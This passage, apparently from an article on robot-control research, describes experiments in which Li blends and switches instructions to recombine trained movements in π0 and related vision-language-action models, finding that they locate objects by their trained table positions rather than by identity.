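The second row of the table matters most for whether skills are reusable. Li gave π0 the first trained sentence, then switched to the second partway through, without touching the network's activations. This alone raised success from 9 to 69 percent. π0 can evidently stop one trained movement midway and continue with part of another, and ordinary sentences are enough to trigger each part. It fails when a single new sentence has to trigger both in the right order. Coaching π0.7 worked in much the same way, with a person supplying the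 steps. Blending also needs a person to choose the two tasks and the timing. Li had to shorten the transition for one task, in which the bottle stood close to the bowl. Switching instructions worked much less well for the other models, with success rates of 35 percent for π0-FAST, 2 percent for UniVLA and zero for OpenVLA-OFT, so the result may not hold for VLAs in general.

The parts that π0 recombines are also tied to places. In four of the 20 tasks, Li put a new object where a familiar one had stood in training, and moved the familiar one elsewhere on the table. To get the orange juice onto the stove, Li used the representation of a task with the wine bottle. The arm went to the bottle's old position instead of the bottle, and picked up the juice. A version of the method that also blended the input words succeeded in 85 percent of trials on these four tasks. Inside π0, "wine bottle" seems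 to mean roughly "whatever stands in this spot". Blending therefore makes π0 a more flexible task selector, which can join the start of one trained movement to the end of another, but it doesn't give the model a goal it can use to locate an object.

Li found the same pattern in LIBERO's Object suite without editing any activations. Targets in that suite appear in only two places, the centre of the scene and the top right corner. Li gave the instruction "pick up the cream cheese" for every target in the centre and "pick up the alphabet soup" for every target in the corner, whatever the object was. π0 still fetched the intended object in 94 percent of trials, and π0-FAST, UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT did so in 86 to 99 percent. When Li moved the targets to a third place, all four models failed every time. The gripper went to the target's original position, picked up whatever was there and dropped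 it in the basket.
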